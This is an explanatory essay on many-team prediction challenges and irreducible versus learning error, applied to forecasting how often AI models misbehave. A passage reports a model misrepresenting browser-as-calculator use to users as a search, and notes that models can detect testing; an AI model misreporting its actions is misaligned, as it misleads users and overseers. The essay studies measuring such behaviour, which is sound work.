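# Measuring how predictable AI model behaviour is with many-team prediction challenges

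## What is a many-team prediction challenge, and what could it measure about an AI model?

A many-team prediction challenge is a research contest in which many groups receive the same data and try to predict the same outcomes, which the organisers keep secret until the predictions are in. Most organisers run these contests to find the best method, but the best score is also evidence of how predictable the outcomes are. If a hundred capable teams try everything they can think of and none gets close, the outcomes are probably hard for anyone to predict from those data. Social scientists have used this design to study how predictable people's lives are. AI researchers could use it to measure how well anyone can predict what a model will do.

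Developers have a practical reason to want that measurement. Before releasing a model, they would like to know where it will fail, such as which requests will get it to produce forbidden content or how often it will mislead users about its own work. Companies already test for this, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, that most tests before release give little evidence about how often misbehaviour will occur in real use. Testers tend to choose prompts for their difficulty, they miss much of what users ask, and models can often detect that they are being tested.

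They instead took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or a little under 7. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. On average over the 20 categories, their forecasts did not beat the naive guess that every rate would stay the same as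 the previous model's, but they did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The team attributes the factor-of-21 error mainly to its simulation, which did not reproduce the real product's working environment closely enough. It estimates that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This diagnosis is reasonable, because the simulation went wrong even when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. But this was a single attempt by one team with private data, so we can't tell whether another team would have got every category within ten per cent or whether a factor of 2.5 is near the best anyone could manage.

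### The common task method

The common task method, a design long used by machine-learning researchers, helps here. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used it for the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest on the lives of American families.

The organiser picks the outcomes to predict and one measure of error, then splits the cases into training cases and hidden cases. Teams see the background information for every case, but the outcomes only for the training cases. They may use any technique, from a four-variable regression to a large neural network, and they submit a prediction for every hidden case. The organiser often sets aside some of the hidden cases for a leaderboard, where teams can check their progress during the contest. The final scores come from the remaining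 hidden cases, called the holdout data, on which no team has had any feedback.

Hiding the outcomes guards against overfitting. A flexible enough program can memorise its training cases, including their chance details, and so predict them very well while learning little that applies to new ones.

The method spread partly because funding collapsed. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that the field relied on glamorous theory while producing poor translations. Funding for the subject disappeared for decades, and returned after a group at IBM began training translation programs on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. By the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had adopted common tasks for translation research, with a government standards institute to guard the test data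 and act as referee. Sponsors could then use the scores instead of having to judge whether a theory was deep. DARPA later ran similar contests on fingerprints, speaker identification and much else. In the Netflix contest, a famous commercial example, teams predicted customers' film ratings and the winners received $1 million. Netflix never used the winning algorithm, so a contest can evidently teach people a lot about how well something can be predicted without yielding a product.

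The linguist Mark Liberman, who called the design the "common task framework", summed up the experience of these contests by saying that error rates fall by a steady percentage each year until they level off, at a level that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Engineers mostly care about the decline, but anyone who wants to measure predictability cares about the error rate that remains when it stops.

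Sceptics can doubt a single team's result whether it reports high or low accuracy. High accuracy may come from overfitting, or from trying twenty analyses and publishing the luckiest, but testing on holdout data largely addresses these concerns. Low accuracy may only mean that a more skilled team would have done better. Using many teams helps with this second doubt because, as Salganik and colleagues argue, it is hard to blame a poor result on one researcher or one method when hundreds of researchers chose their own methods and none predicted well.

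"Easily" is the right word, I think most statisticians would agree, because the sceptic keeps some ground.

The teams may all miss the same pattern or have too few training cases, and later methods may predict better. The best score is therefore only a lower-bound estimate of the prediction ceiling, the best accuracy possible with the given information. Salganik and colleagues also limit their result to particular outcomes, measured in one study of one group of people. Conclusions from a contest on an AI model would likewise need to be limited to the model and prompts tested.

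### Measures of error

The usual score for predictions of quantities is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. If a team predicts school grades of 3.0 and 2.5 and the true grades are 3.5 and 2.5, the squared differences are 0.25 and 0, and the mean squared error is 0.125.

That number is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how much the grades vary. Salganik and colleagues therefore report a holdout R-squared, which compares the team with someone who predicts the training average for every case:

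R² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average)

If predicting the average gives a total squared error of 50 and the team's predictions give 40, R² is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions as accurate as the average score 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a model gave a forbidden answer, a predictor can state a probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If a predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to something that happens and 0.2 to something that doesn't, the score is ((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²)/2 = 0.025.

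The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale, while forecasting 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.21.

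*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the prediction of AI systems' successes and failures as a research field, gives an example in which 0.21 is the best possible score. A biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a predictor who knows this and says 0.7 on every toss scores 0.21. In the rain example, a forecaster who could not tell one day from another also scored 0.21, but a better forecaster scored half that. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a better prediction is possible.

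The Brier score can also mislead when misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a predictor who always says 0.001 gets a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks very good, but the predictions don't help find the bad prompts. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two prompts that caused misbehaviour had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and two harmless ones had 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same if every predicted risk is halved. This makes it a poor guide to whether the probabilities are right.

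### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The software repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

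Suppose a model receives a dubious request and assigns a probability of 0.97 to "Sorry" as its opening word and 0.03 to "Sure". Most runs will begin a refusal, but about three in a hundred will begin with "Sure". Those runs are much more likely to go on and comply, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Developers can make the software always choose the most probable token, but chat products commonly sample from the probabilities instead.

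There is often no yes-or-no answer to whether a given prompt makes a model misbehave, because the model may misbehave in some runs and not in others. The prompt has a rate of misbehaviour, and a single run is one sample.

### Triggers and future capabilities

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists ten situations in which someone might want to predict something about an AI system, including whether a self-driving car will finish a trip through fog, how many working hours a coding assistant will save, and how dependent a user will become on a chatbot. None of them requires the predictor to guess the system's exact output. Someone may be able to predict whether an answer will be safe without any idea what the answer will be.

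Two of the ten matter most for safety before release. In one, a provider wants to predict from a prompt, and from the model's record on similar prompts, whether the answer would break the safety rules, so that it can turn the prompt away. The provider is predicting triggers, the inputs that make an existing model misbehave. This is harder than recognising a bad answer once it has been written, as a filter on finished answers does. In the other, a company wants to predict how well a planned larger model will perform, given the computing power, the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

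Contests on triggers and on future capabilities would be very different. A trigger contest deals with single prompts and a model that already exists, so the organiser can produce fresh holdout data by running the model on thousands of new prompts, several times each. The main difficulty is that the behaviours of interest are rare. OpenAI puts the limit of its own simulation at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and an organiser who sampled ordinary conversations would face a similar limit. A contest on future capabilities usually concerns a collection of tasks and a model that nobody has trained yet. Each new model in the holdout data requires a training run, so even a very well-funded contest would include few models, and the teams may wait months for their scores.

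### Predictable from what?

An information set is everything a predictor is allowed to know before predicting. The term comes from economics. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon call a quantity y intrinsically unpredictable with respect to an information set I if knowing everything in I leaves the probabilities of y's values unchanged. In symbols, D(y | I) = D(y), where D is the probability distribution. The next throw of a die is unpredictable in this sense to someone who knows all its earlier throws. Because the definition is relative to I, the same quantity can be unpredictable given one information set and quite predictable given a larger one.

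Hendry and Mizon also prove that a predictor who loses part of the information will generally make less accurate predictions, though not systematically too high or too low. An analysis by Burnell and colleagues, reported in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, shows this loss of accuracy in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to navigate to rewards. The analysis compared predictors that had different information about the same agents and results. A predictor that knew only the overall success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248. Knowing each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding the features of each task lowered it to 0.148. With just three of those features (the reward's size, distance and position), the score was 0.154.

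OpenAI's simulation shows the effect for misbehaviour. When the company replaced its own recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats that an outside auditor could use, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor and a developer could therefore honestly give different answers about how predictable the same model is.

Predictors need resources as well as knowledge. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor from a given family can reach within a given budget of computing power, data or time. The budget matters more for language models than for people, because a person's past cannot be rerun. A team that holds a model's parameters can rerun the model as often as its budget allows, and with unlimited computing power it could in principle work out the exact probability of every answer.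 Teams that may run the model on the very prompt in question are mostly estimating a rate from a sample. Teams that see only the prompt and some old transcripts face a much harder problem. The organiser therefore has to decide what teams may see and run before their scores can be interpreted.

Hendry and Mizon's reassuring result about lost information holds only if the process that generates the outcomes stays the same. When that process shifts without warning, as in a financial crisis, forecasts can be systematically wrong. In a trigger contest, the organiser can meet this condition by drawing the training prompts and the hidden prompts at random from one pool and leaving the model unchanged. The organiser can't do this when teams must predict the behaviour of a model larger than any they have data on. If every team then fails, they may have had too little information, or the pattern may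 have changed at the new size, and recruiting more teams would not show which.

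## What did challenges in social science find?

The Fragile Families Challenge, which ran from March to August 2017, was based on a long study of children and their parents. Researchers recruited several thousand families who had a baby in a large US city around 2000, with a particular interest in unmarried parents. They interviewed the mother and father at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They later added interviews with teachers, other carers and the children, and on home visits they tested vocabulary, measured height and weight, and took notes on the neighbourhood. By the time the challenge's results came out, social scientists had used these data in more than 750 journal articles.

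When the contest began, the study team had not yet shared the age-15 data with outsiders, so teams could not look up the outcomes. Salganik and colleagues gave teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, but about 73 per cent of the entries were blank. Some families had missed interviews, and many questions applied only to some people. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (a survey measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had gone through an eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families as training data and split the rest between a leaderboard and the holdout data.

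The challenge received valid submissions from 160 teams. The best holdout R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and for GPA, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For GPA, an R² of 0.2 means that the best team's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would have been if the team had predicted the average GPA for every child. At 0.05 the reduction is under 3 per cent. These scores are slightly too high, because the organisers used the same holdout data to pick the best of the 160 submissions and to report its score, so the winners will have benefited from a little luck.

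The organisers also ran a baseline, a regression on four variables that an expert had picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself at age 9, or the closest measure to it in the data. The best submissions beat this baseline only slightly, and many did worse.

### Different methods, similar mistakes

The teams used very different techniques but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two submissions that differed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining the submissions brought no substantial improvement. Averaging many predictions often helps because one team's mistakes partly cancel another's, but here the teams made the same mistakes.

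The size of a prediction's error depended much more on the family than on the technique. Almost every team predicted most children's grades fairly well and made large errors on the same few children. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said the low scores were a great surprise. Because the teams' errors were so similar, he speculated that no approach would do substantially better with the same data. He also doubted that another 13,000 variables would make a big difference, since models using the first 13,000 had done little better than one using four, but he was less sure whether data on more families would help.

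The teams' agreement about which families were hard to predict doesn't show that those families had something unusual in common. The families that every team missed were mostly far from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades, or households that were evicted. Predictions that stay close to the average produce this pattern automatically. Suppose 6 per cent of households face eviction, and two teams with no useful information both predict 6 per cent for everyone. Each team's squared error is 0.0036 for every household that stayed put and about 0.88 for every household that was evicted, so the teams agree perfectly about which households are hard to predict. One would expect the same pattern in the challenge if all the teams had found the same weak signal.

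### Understanding without prediction

The low scores are awkward for social scientists, who had published so much from the same data. Salganik and colleagues offer three possible interpretations. The first is that social scientists understand child development rather poorly, if understanding something requires being able to predict it. The second is that understanding can also come from description or from finding causes. For example, a researcher can carefully measure the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth. The third is that the existing understanding is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives are hard to predict. Meteorologists have such a theory for the weather, so they don't regard a poor forecast for a day months away as a failure of their science.

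The sociologist Garip, in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, leans towards seeing prediction and understanding as separate achievements. Even with very accurate predictions, researchers would still want to know what causes an outcome, because a policy has to change it. Garip also values the contest for making the teams' failures public. If the teams had worked separately, most would never have published their failures, and readers would have seen only the occasional success.

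Garip suspects that the predictions were poor as much because of the data as because of the methods. The surveys may have missed things that matter a great deal to some families, and a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning to perform at its best. Or lives may be too idiosyncratic for anyone to predict well. The contest could not distinguish between these explanations. The organisers have since interviewed some of the children who did much better or worse than predicted, to look for missing factors. Repeating the exercise with far more people could also help.

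### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 Dutch challenge called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands). Teams used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

The teams worked with two data sources. One was a household survey with questions on health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have a child. The organisers knew the outcomes of only 1,382 respondents, and kept 395 of them as holdout data. For the survey, 147 participants in 41 teams submitted 69 models. The other source was the government's registers, which hold records of family ties, income, work, schooling and housing for the whole population. The 12 teams using the registers could train models on data from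 about 4 million people, but had no data on whether those people wanted a child.

The organisers scored the models with F1, a measure for yes-or-no predictions. It combines precision, the share of predicted cases that turn out to be right, with recall, the share of actual cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model scored 0.76, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 0.83 on holdout data from 395 people. When it predicted a child, it was right 91 per cent of the time (its precision), but it found only 66 per cent of the people who had one (its recall). The best register model scored 0.59, with a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent.

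Sivak and colleagues compare these scores with a demographic baseline, a regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, which scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. The best models scored three times as high, but this overstates their advantage, because the baseline predicted a child only for people whose estimated chance was above 50 per cent, while several teams tuned their cut-off to get the highest F1. Since 22 per cent of the survey sample and 15 per cent of the register sample had a child, predicting a child for everyone would have scored about 0.36 and 0.26, higher than the demographic baseline on both. A regression on people's stated intentions scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38 per cent of the submitted models did better.

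The register data's larger scale did not make up for its lack of a question about intentions. F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, which favours the survey, but the register model also had the larger error when the organisers tested both models on the survey's holdout group. Two leading survey models performed substantially worse when the organisers retrained them without the intentions data. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model helped a little, raising F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

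PreFer also provides evidence about Garip's suspicion that a few thousand cases are too few. The organisers retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes and found that adding people beyond about 100,000 improved its predictions only marginally. The Fragile Families study is far smaller, so its size may well have limited how accurate predictions could be. The survey model improved little after about 1,000 people, but the organisers could extend that test only to 1,688, so it provides little evidence about what a survey of 100,000 would achieve. The teams' mistakes overlapped here too. All five of the top register models missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child, and combining models did not help.

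PreFer adds an estimate of the prediction ceiling that does not depend on how well the teams did, which the earlier contest lacked. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions affect who has a child. Couples who want a child try every month, and whether they conceive in a given month is random, with odds that vary with age and from person to person. Some pregnancies end in loss, and some couples who don't want a child have one because contraception fails. The researchers then fitted a simple model to some of the simulated people and scored it on others from the same simulation, so that its only errors came from chance.

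If contraceptive failure accounts for 1 per cent of births, the simulated ceiling on F1 is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for 17 per cent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fall to 0.86 and 0.88. The real scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are well below even these, so the biology of conception explains only part of the failure to predict births. The rest could be due to missing information or to chance in other parts of life, such as a break-up or a lost job. The simulation leaves out such events, and the people in it never change their minds, so the true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, though better medical data might help predict some of what the simulation treats as luck.

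### Deaths in Denmark

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion and contrasted it directly with the Fragile Families result. They used Danish registers, which cover about 6 million people and record events to the day. They represented each person's life from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a pay rise or a move to another town, much as a text is a sequence of words. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on these sequences and named the model life2vec.

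Life2vec's main test was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was 11 per cent better than the baselines, which included actuarial life tables, logistic regression and older kinds of neural network. Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four personality questions better than random guessing, and beat an older type of network by a clear margin on two of them.

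The result shows that a complex model with detailed data can beat simple ones at predicting an important life outcome, but not that lives are highly predictable. Squaring life2vec's correlation score of 0.41 gives about 0.17, a rough counterpart of R² that is close to what the best Fragile Families teams managed for school grades. The comparison is loose, because life2vec's score is based on yes-or-no predictions and includes a correction for people whose fate is unknown. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is about wording, since one group calls this level of accuracy "accurate" and the other calls it "not very accurate".

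The outcomes and the data were also different. Life2vec used people's diagnoses, which are closely connected to the risk of dying, and it did better for people with more health events on record. PreFer tested the method more directly, because one team adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers. It scored 0.57, as did a large language model that another team had trained on life histories written as ordinary text. A standard ensemble of decision trees won with 0.59. PreFer's organisers had withheld medical treatments and prescriptions as too sensitive, so life2vec's advantage in Denmark may have come mostly from the health records. Predicting deaths in Denmark successfully doesn't contradict Salganik and colleagues' narrow claim.

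### Averages and individuals

The teams in all this work predicted outcomes for particular people. Averages over many people should be easier to predict, because individual quirks cancel out. A contest called CPC18 included both kinds of prediction, using experiments in which people choose between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the set-up. A participant might choose between 3 shekels for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 shekels. They would face the same choice 25 times, and from the sixth round on they would see how both options had turned out.

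In the main track, teams received data on 210 such problems and had to predict, for 60 new ones, the share of people who would choose a given option in each block of five rounds. Twenty teams submitted a model. The organisers report the scores as an "equivalent number of observations", and the winner's was 23.7. This means the winning model predicted a person's behaviour on a new problem about as well as the average choice of 24 other people who had faced the same problem.

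Psychological theory helped entrants a lot. The organisers had published a baseline built on BEAST, a model in which people mainly respond to the average payoff of each gamble and to the chance of regretting their choice. The winning team gave BEAST's predictions, along with simpler features based on the same theory, to a machine-learning program. An entry closely based on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second with 22.7, well within the margin of error of the winner's score. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2. Theory also helped when data was plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning model also beat neural networks with extensive training data on two large datasets.

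In the other track, teams predicted the choices of individuals. The organisers chose 30 people and hid each person's choices on five problems. Teams could see the 625 choices each person had made on 25 other problems, and what at least 90 other people had chosen on the hidden problems. The baseline predicted that everyone would behave like the average participant. None of the 12 submissions beat it, and the winning entry was little more than a variant of the same average.

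The individuals may still have been predictable, because if nearly everyone prefers one gamble, the average is a good prediction for each person. The teams failed at the narrower task of using a person's record to predict how that person would differ from everyone else. The equivalent for AI would be predicting how one model will differ from others like it. Williams and colleagues had similar trouble beating the previous model's rates at OpenAI.

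### Forecasts during a pandemic

National averages can also be hard to predict when the country is changing. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of scientists 39 months of US data on 12 monthly series, including life satisfaction, support for each of the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020, soon after the Covid-19 pandemic began. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months using six more months of data.

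The organisers measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average month-to-month change in the historical data. If a series used to move by 2 points a month and the forecasts are off by 6 points on average, the MASE is 3. A MASE of 1 means the forecasts were about as accurate as assuming "next month will be the same as this month" had been in the historical data.

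In the first tournament, the average forecast scored worse than 1 on nine of the 12 series. That is a harsh standard, because it is based on the calmer years before the pandemic. The comparison with three simple baselines is stronger evidence against the forecasts, since the baselines were tested on the same year. These were the historical average, a random walk (in which each month's value is the last one plus a random change) and a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on only one series in the first tournament and five in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate than the average of 802 members of the public, although they did better on four series. Even against the five best forecasts for each series, a straight line had the smaller error about half the time.

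In the first tournament, the average MASE was higher for the first six months (3.16) than for the last six (2.59), although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. Many series had jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards their old values, while the teams had kept their forecasts close to the last figures they had seen. Hendry and Mizon warn about this sort of sudden shift. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the error for the same six months fell from 2.54 in the May forecasts to 1.99 in the October ones, which used newer data. The organisers credit the newer data rather than the shorter horizon. That is plausible because the more distant months had been easier to forecast in the first tournament, but the October teams had both advantages and the data can't fully separate them.

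### Time gaps and rich data

The challenges used different measures of accuracy, so their scores don't form a single ranking of what is predictable. They also differed in several ways at once, including the time between the background data and the outcomes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, six years passed between the last background interview and the outcomes. In PreFer the gap was at most three years, and in the forecasting tournaments at most one. In CPC18 there was no real gap, because people faced the hidden problems under the same conditions as the other problems. A longer gap leaves more room for events that nobody could have recorded at the start, so it probably explains some of the difficulty of predicting children's lives. But no organiser varied the gap while keeping the people and the outcome the same, so the size of its effect is unknown.

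The evidence is better on how rich the data need to be, and it suggests that the number of variables matters less than whether a few of them are closely related to the outcome. In the Netherlands, one question about plans for children improved predictions more than most of what the teams could add to it. The four-variable baseline for American families included the outcome itself, or a similar measure, from six years earlier. For individual gamblers, the teams could not predict choices better than by using what other people had chosen in the same problem. In a challenge on AI behaviour, the obvious counterparts are an earlier model's rate of misbehaviour and the same model's record on similar prompts. If the organisers leave these out of the baseline, the teams will look more skilful than they are, as PreFer's teams did against its demographic baseline.

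## When does the best score of many teams show a limit?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best team explained about a fifth of the variation in children's grades. The other four-fifths may have depended on things nobody recorded, or on patterns in the records that none of the 160 teams found. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard result from statistics to separate these two explanations.

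### Irreducible error and learning error

Let Y be the outcome and X the information about a case, such as a family's survey answers or the text of a prompt. Cases with the same X can have different outcomes. A predictor can't tell these cases apart, so it has to give them all the same prediction, and the one with the lowest squared error is their average outcome, written E(Y | X). A real predictor usually gives some other value, f(X), because it has learned from a limited number of training cases. Its error on any one case is the sum of two gaps:

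Y − f(X) = [Y − E(Y | X)] + [E(Y | X) − f(X)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. Among cases with the same X, the second bracket is constant and the first averages zero, because it measures distances from the group's own average. The product therefore averages zero too, which leaves:

expected squared error = average variance of Y given X + average of [E(Y | X) − f(X)]²

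Lundberg and colleagues call the average variance the irreducible error and the other term the learning error. The derivation assumes that the organiser drew the training cases and the new cases at random from the same population.

Suppose four children gave identical survey answers and have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Their mean is 3.0 and the variance around it is 0.625, so no predictor that uses only the survey can get a mean squared error below 0.625. A team that predicts 2.8 for each child adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04 and scores 0.665. The Brier score splits in the same way, because the average of yes-or-no outcomes is a probability. If a prompt makes a model misbehave in 70 per cent of runs, the irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a team that predicts 0.6 scores 0.22.

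The chosen outcome and the information set determine the irreducible error. A better method or more training cases can reduce only the learning error.

A contest measures only the sum of the learning error and the irreducible error. Since the learning error can't be negative, the irreducible error can't be larger than the best team's total error. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so apart from chance in the holdout data, at most 81 per cent of the variance was unpredictable from that survey. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 81 per cent. Concluding that grades are only 19 per cent predictable from the survey requires a separate argument that the winning team had almost no learning error.

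### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families to find out where the errors came from. They treated the winning model for grades as roughly the best anyone could have done with the expertise available at the time. The children whose grades it predicted badly were therefore the most likely to show why prediction had failed.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues explain how they chose the families. They divided the holdout children in each of three cities into thirds by predicted grade average. From each third they picked the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others at random, one each from the lower, middle and upper part of the remaining range. Seven of the 45 selected families did not take part,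 and the researchers replaced two of those, leaving 40.

Sixteen researchers, working in pairs, held 114 interviews with 73 young adults and carers. The main interviewer did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction, so could not steer the conversation towards an explanation. The second interviewer knew and asked follow-up questions at the end.

Some of the stories involve events that happened after the last survey the teams could use. Bella's parents were married and had steady jobs, and her mother remembered her as a happy child. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Her predicted grade average was 3.06, and her actual one was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term when he attended an online school from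 the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and he said he got As in later years.

In other cases, the researchers could have recorded something important by the time the child was 9, but did not. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

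The survey had also measured some things too coarsely. Hennessey, at age 9, chose "not very close" to describe her relationship with her mother, the most distant of the four answers. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25.

Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error. The missing facts differed from child to child, so the interviews yielded no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

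They rely on arithmetic instead of interviews for learning error. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would still be 2 to the power of 12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No two children in the data match on every variable, so a program has no exact match to learn from. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only the effects of single variables and of pairs, a program would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 training families. Asking more questions lowers the irreducible error but makes the best rule harder to learn, so total error may rise or fall.

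The interviews make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible, but they can't show how much. Whether Bella's grades were unpredictable depends on how other children with her survey answers would have done, and there are no such children. If they would have averaged 2.3, about half of the gap between her predicted and actual grades was learning error. Lundberg and colleagues write that a trained model can't distinguish Hennessey from anyone else who chose "not very close", but this is true only of that one question. The model also had her mother's interviews and notes from home visits, and a better prediction rule might have detected the trouble from those.

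Hindsight is also a problem, because almost any life contains something that could explain a bad term. Keeping the main interviewer uninformed reduces this risk. A stronger test would count how often deaths, moves and family fights occurred among children whose grades matched the predictions.

The balance between the two errors would be very different in a contest on triggers. If teams see the whole input and the model does not change, no event like the death of Bella's father can happen between the information and the outcome. The input then fixes the probability of every answer, so the irreducible error is no larger than the noise floor, and any error above that is learning error. A poor best score would mean either that the model's answers are very random or that the teams failed to learn the rule. Hiding part of the input, such as the developer's instructions to the model, would add irreducible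 error of the kind seen in Lola's case.

### Practical limits and permanent ones

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to how researchers use the word "irreducible". A limit on accuracy applies only to a given set of information, and researchers keep finding new information and better ways to measure what they already record. Yan and Rahal reserve the word for randomness that would remain even if researchers measured everything relevant perfectly and knew exactly how it produced the outcome. They divide the rest of the error into three removable parts, caused by an imperfect model, poor measurement of the background information and poor measurement of the outcome.

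On this accounting, the errors for Lola and Hennessey are removable, because a better survey would have reduced them. Part of the error for Charles may be removable too, because his "grade average" was his own report of one unusual term, and an average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction.

Yan and Rahal give children's essays as one example of new information. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, a later study of people born in Britain in 1958, used language models to make predictions from such essays. Researchers could not have done this when those children were at school. Yan and Rahal also cite life2vec as evidence that new data are beginning to allow high accuracy, but this is a generous reading because life2vec's scores were modest.

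They also argue that nobody can know when all the removable error has gone. An announcement by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where both work, makes the stronger claim that in open and dynamic systems, people can never know whether improvement is possible unless the predictions are already perfect.

The challenge's organisers, Salganik and colleagues, have a good reply to the point about information, since they claimed only "practical limits to the predictability of life outcomes in some settings". Lundberg and colleagues likewise define irreducible error relative to a task, and say that the way to reduce it is to change the task. Both sides therefore accept that better data could raise the best achievable score, and much of this dispute is about what "limit" means.

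The point about knowledge is harder to answer, because it applies even when the information set stays the same. The organisers can say that a practical limit doesn't require zero learning error. It describes what hundreds of capable people achieved with the methods of 2017, which an official deciding whether to buy a prediction tool needs to know. But it gives little assurance that teams with newer methods would also fail. Lundberg and colleagues need more than a practical limit when they attribute particular children's results to irreducible error.

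Yan and Rahal's argument is weaker for closed systems. Anyone who knows the odds of a biased coin can calculate the best possible Brier score, even though their predictions will be far from perfect. A language model with fixed parameters and known sampling software is much more like this coin than like a child growing up in a changing city.

### Agreement, averaging and more data

When organisers can't calculate the irreducible error, they have to judge from indirect signs whether the best team came close to it. In the Fragile Families results, the most striking sign is agreement among the teams: their submissions predicted each other much better than they predicted the actual outcomes.

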